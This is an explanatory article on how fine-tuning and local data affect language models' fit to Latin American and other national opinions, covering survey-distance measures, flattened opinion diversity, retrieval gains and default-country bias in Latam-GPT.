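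To compare the models' answers with people's, they measured how far the answers would have to move along the scale, on average, for the two sets to match:

distance = (1/9) × Σ |F_people(k) − F_model(k)|, for k from 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of answers at k or below. If half the people answer 1, half answer 10, and the model always answers 5, then half the model's answers must move four steps to match people's and half must move five. The average is 4.5 steps out of a possible 9, so the distance is 0.5.

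For each of two models, they picked the five groups that it matched worst. These were all American for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B. They fine-tuned Bielik on 1,180 examples and Qwen on 1,003, each pairing a survey question on a subject other than religion with a group's most common answer. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original numbers unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows the average change in distance on the question about God, so a negative number means a better match.

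| Groups | Bielik-11B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The five target groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |

Bielik improved on all five of its targets, although the training examples never mentioned religion. But it probably didn't learn much about Americans in particular, since it improved on only six of the twelve other American groups and got worse on the rest. Training seems to have pushed its answers up the scale for everyone. That moved them closer to the answers of the fairly religious Slovaks and further from those of the Chinese, about half of whom answer 1. For the oldest and least educated Chinese men, the distance rose by 251%.

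Training Qwen on Chinese answers made its answers about the Chinese worse. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model may be too small or that its earlier preference training may have made it harder to change, but they tested neither idea.

The results come from a single question and include no Latin American country, but they suggest a risk for the region. Training one model on answers from devout Guatemalans could make it worse at representing Uruguayans, who are more secular. With LoRA, a developer can avoid this by keeping a separate set of additional numbers for each country and loading the right one, though the software then has to identify which country the user is in.

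### When a better fit means fewer opinions

A model can also match a country better on average by ignoring the people who disagree with the majority. *Aligned but Flattened*, by Jingshen Zhang, Shaoyang Xu and Wenxuan Zhang, looked for this effect in six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Bolivia and Uruguay, and made sure the examples contained varied opinions. They then asked the models to answer as particular people, described by details such as age, region, class and marital status.

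Fine-tuning brought all six models closer to people's real answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but it also made the models' answers much more alike. On a measure of how much answers differed between people from different countries, real people scored 37.9, the original models 17.5 to 31.2, and the fine-tuned models 0.5 to 10.6. On average, people chose 3.61 different options per question, while the fine-tuned models chose 1.06 to 1.71. A fine-tuned model therefore often gave the same answer for everyone, whatever their country or circumstances.

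When researchers score a model by how often it matches each person's answer, a model that always gives the most common answer can score higher than one that reproduces the actual split. In an invented example, 60% of Bolivians choose option A and 40% choose B, and nothing in their descriptions shows who chose which. A model that answers in the same proportions will match a given person with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. A model that always answers A will match 60% of the time, even though it never gives the answer that 40% of Bolivians chose.

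Some of the fine-tuned models settled on a view that wasn't even the majority's. In the survey, 53.8% of respondents said they trusted people of another nationality "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. The match with real answers can also get worse for particular people. For one description of a Nigerian, the Qwen models' match fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

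These were small models answering questionnaires, and Zhang and colleagues did not test preference training. CENIA hasn't described its fine-tuning examples in enough detail to tell whether Latam-GPT has the same problem. A developer can check for it by testing whether the model still gives different answers for, say, a young woman in La Paz and an old farmer in the lowlands, as well as whether it gets the Bolivian average right.

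### What local data can repair

Local data is the right remedy when a model lacks the facts, as Sabiá-4 shows with Brazilian laws. A model can also be given this data along with a question, without further training. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, gave a model relevant facts from a structured database with each LatamQA question. This cut the number of wrong answers by 72%, and by 78% when they designed the database with the test in mind. Ordinary retrieval, which looks up passages of text, did slightly better still.

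Those gains are far larger than Latam-GPT's on CHOCLO, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. Retrieval also lets a developer correct a fact without retraining the model, but it works only if the software finds the right source. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models with web search used less local and less diverse news than search engines did. A library of checked regional documents would be a safer source than the open web.

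A model trained on more local text can still assume the wrong country when the user doesn't name one. Brazil and Mexico supplied most of the material for the early version of Latam-GPT, according to Context. Its answers may therefore reflect Spain less and Mexico more than other models' answers do, which would help Mexicans but not necessarily Hondurans.

The acronym SAT, which both Mexico's and Guatemala's tax authorities use, shows how this could happen. Suppose a regional collection has 20 pages about Mexico's SAT for every page about Guatemala's. When someone asks how to get an appointment at the SAT, a model that reproduces those proportions will answer for Mexico about 95% of the time (20 out of 21). Doubling the collection in the same proportions would give the model more information about both offices but leave the 95% unchanged.

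Fine-tuning can shift a model's default country again, as it did towards Japan in the OLMo models. Nobody has published a test of which country Latam-GPT defaults to, or which country's words it uses, when the prompt doesn't name one. In the sample code on its model card, CENIA uses the system prompt to ask for "a focus on Latin America and the Caribbean". A developer in Guatemala who copies that code should add the country's name to the prompt.
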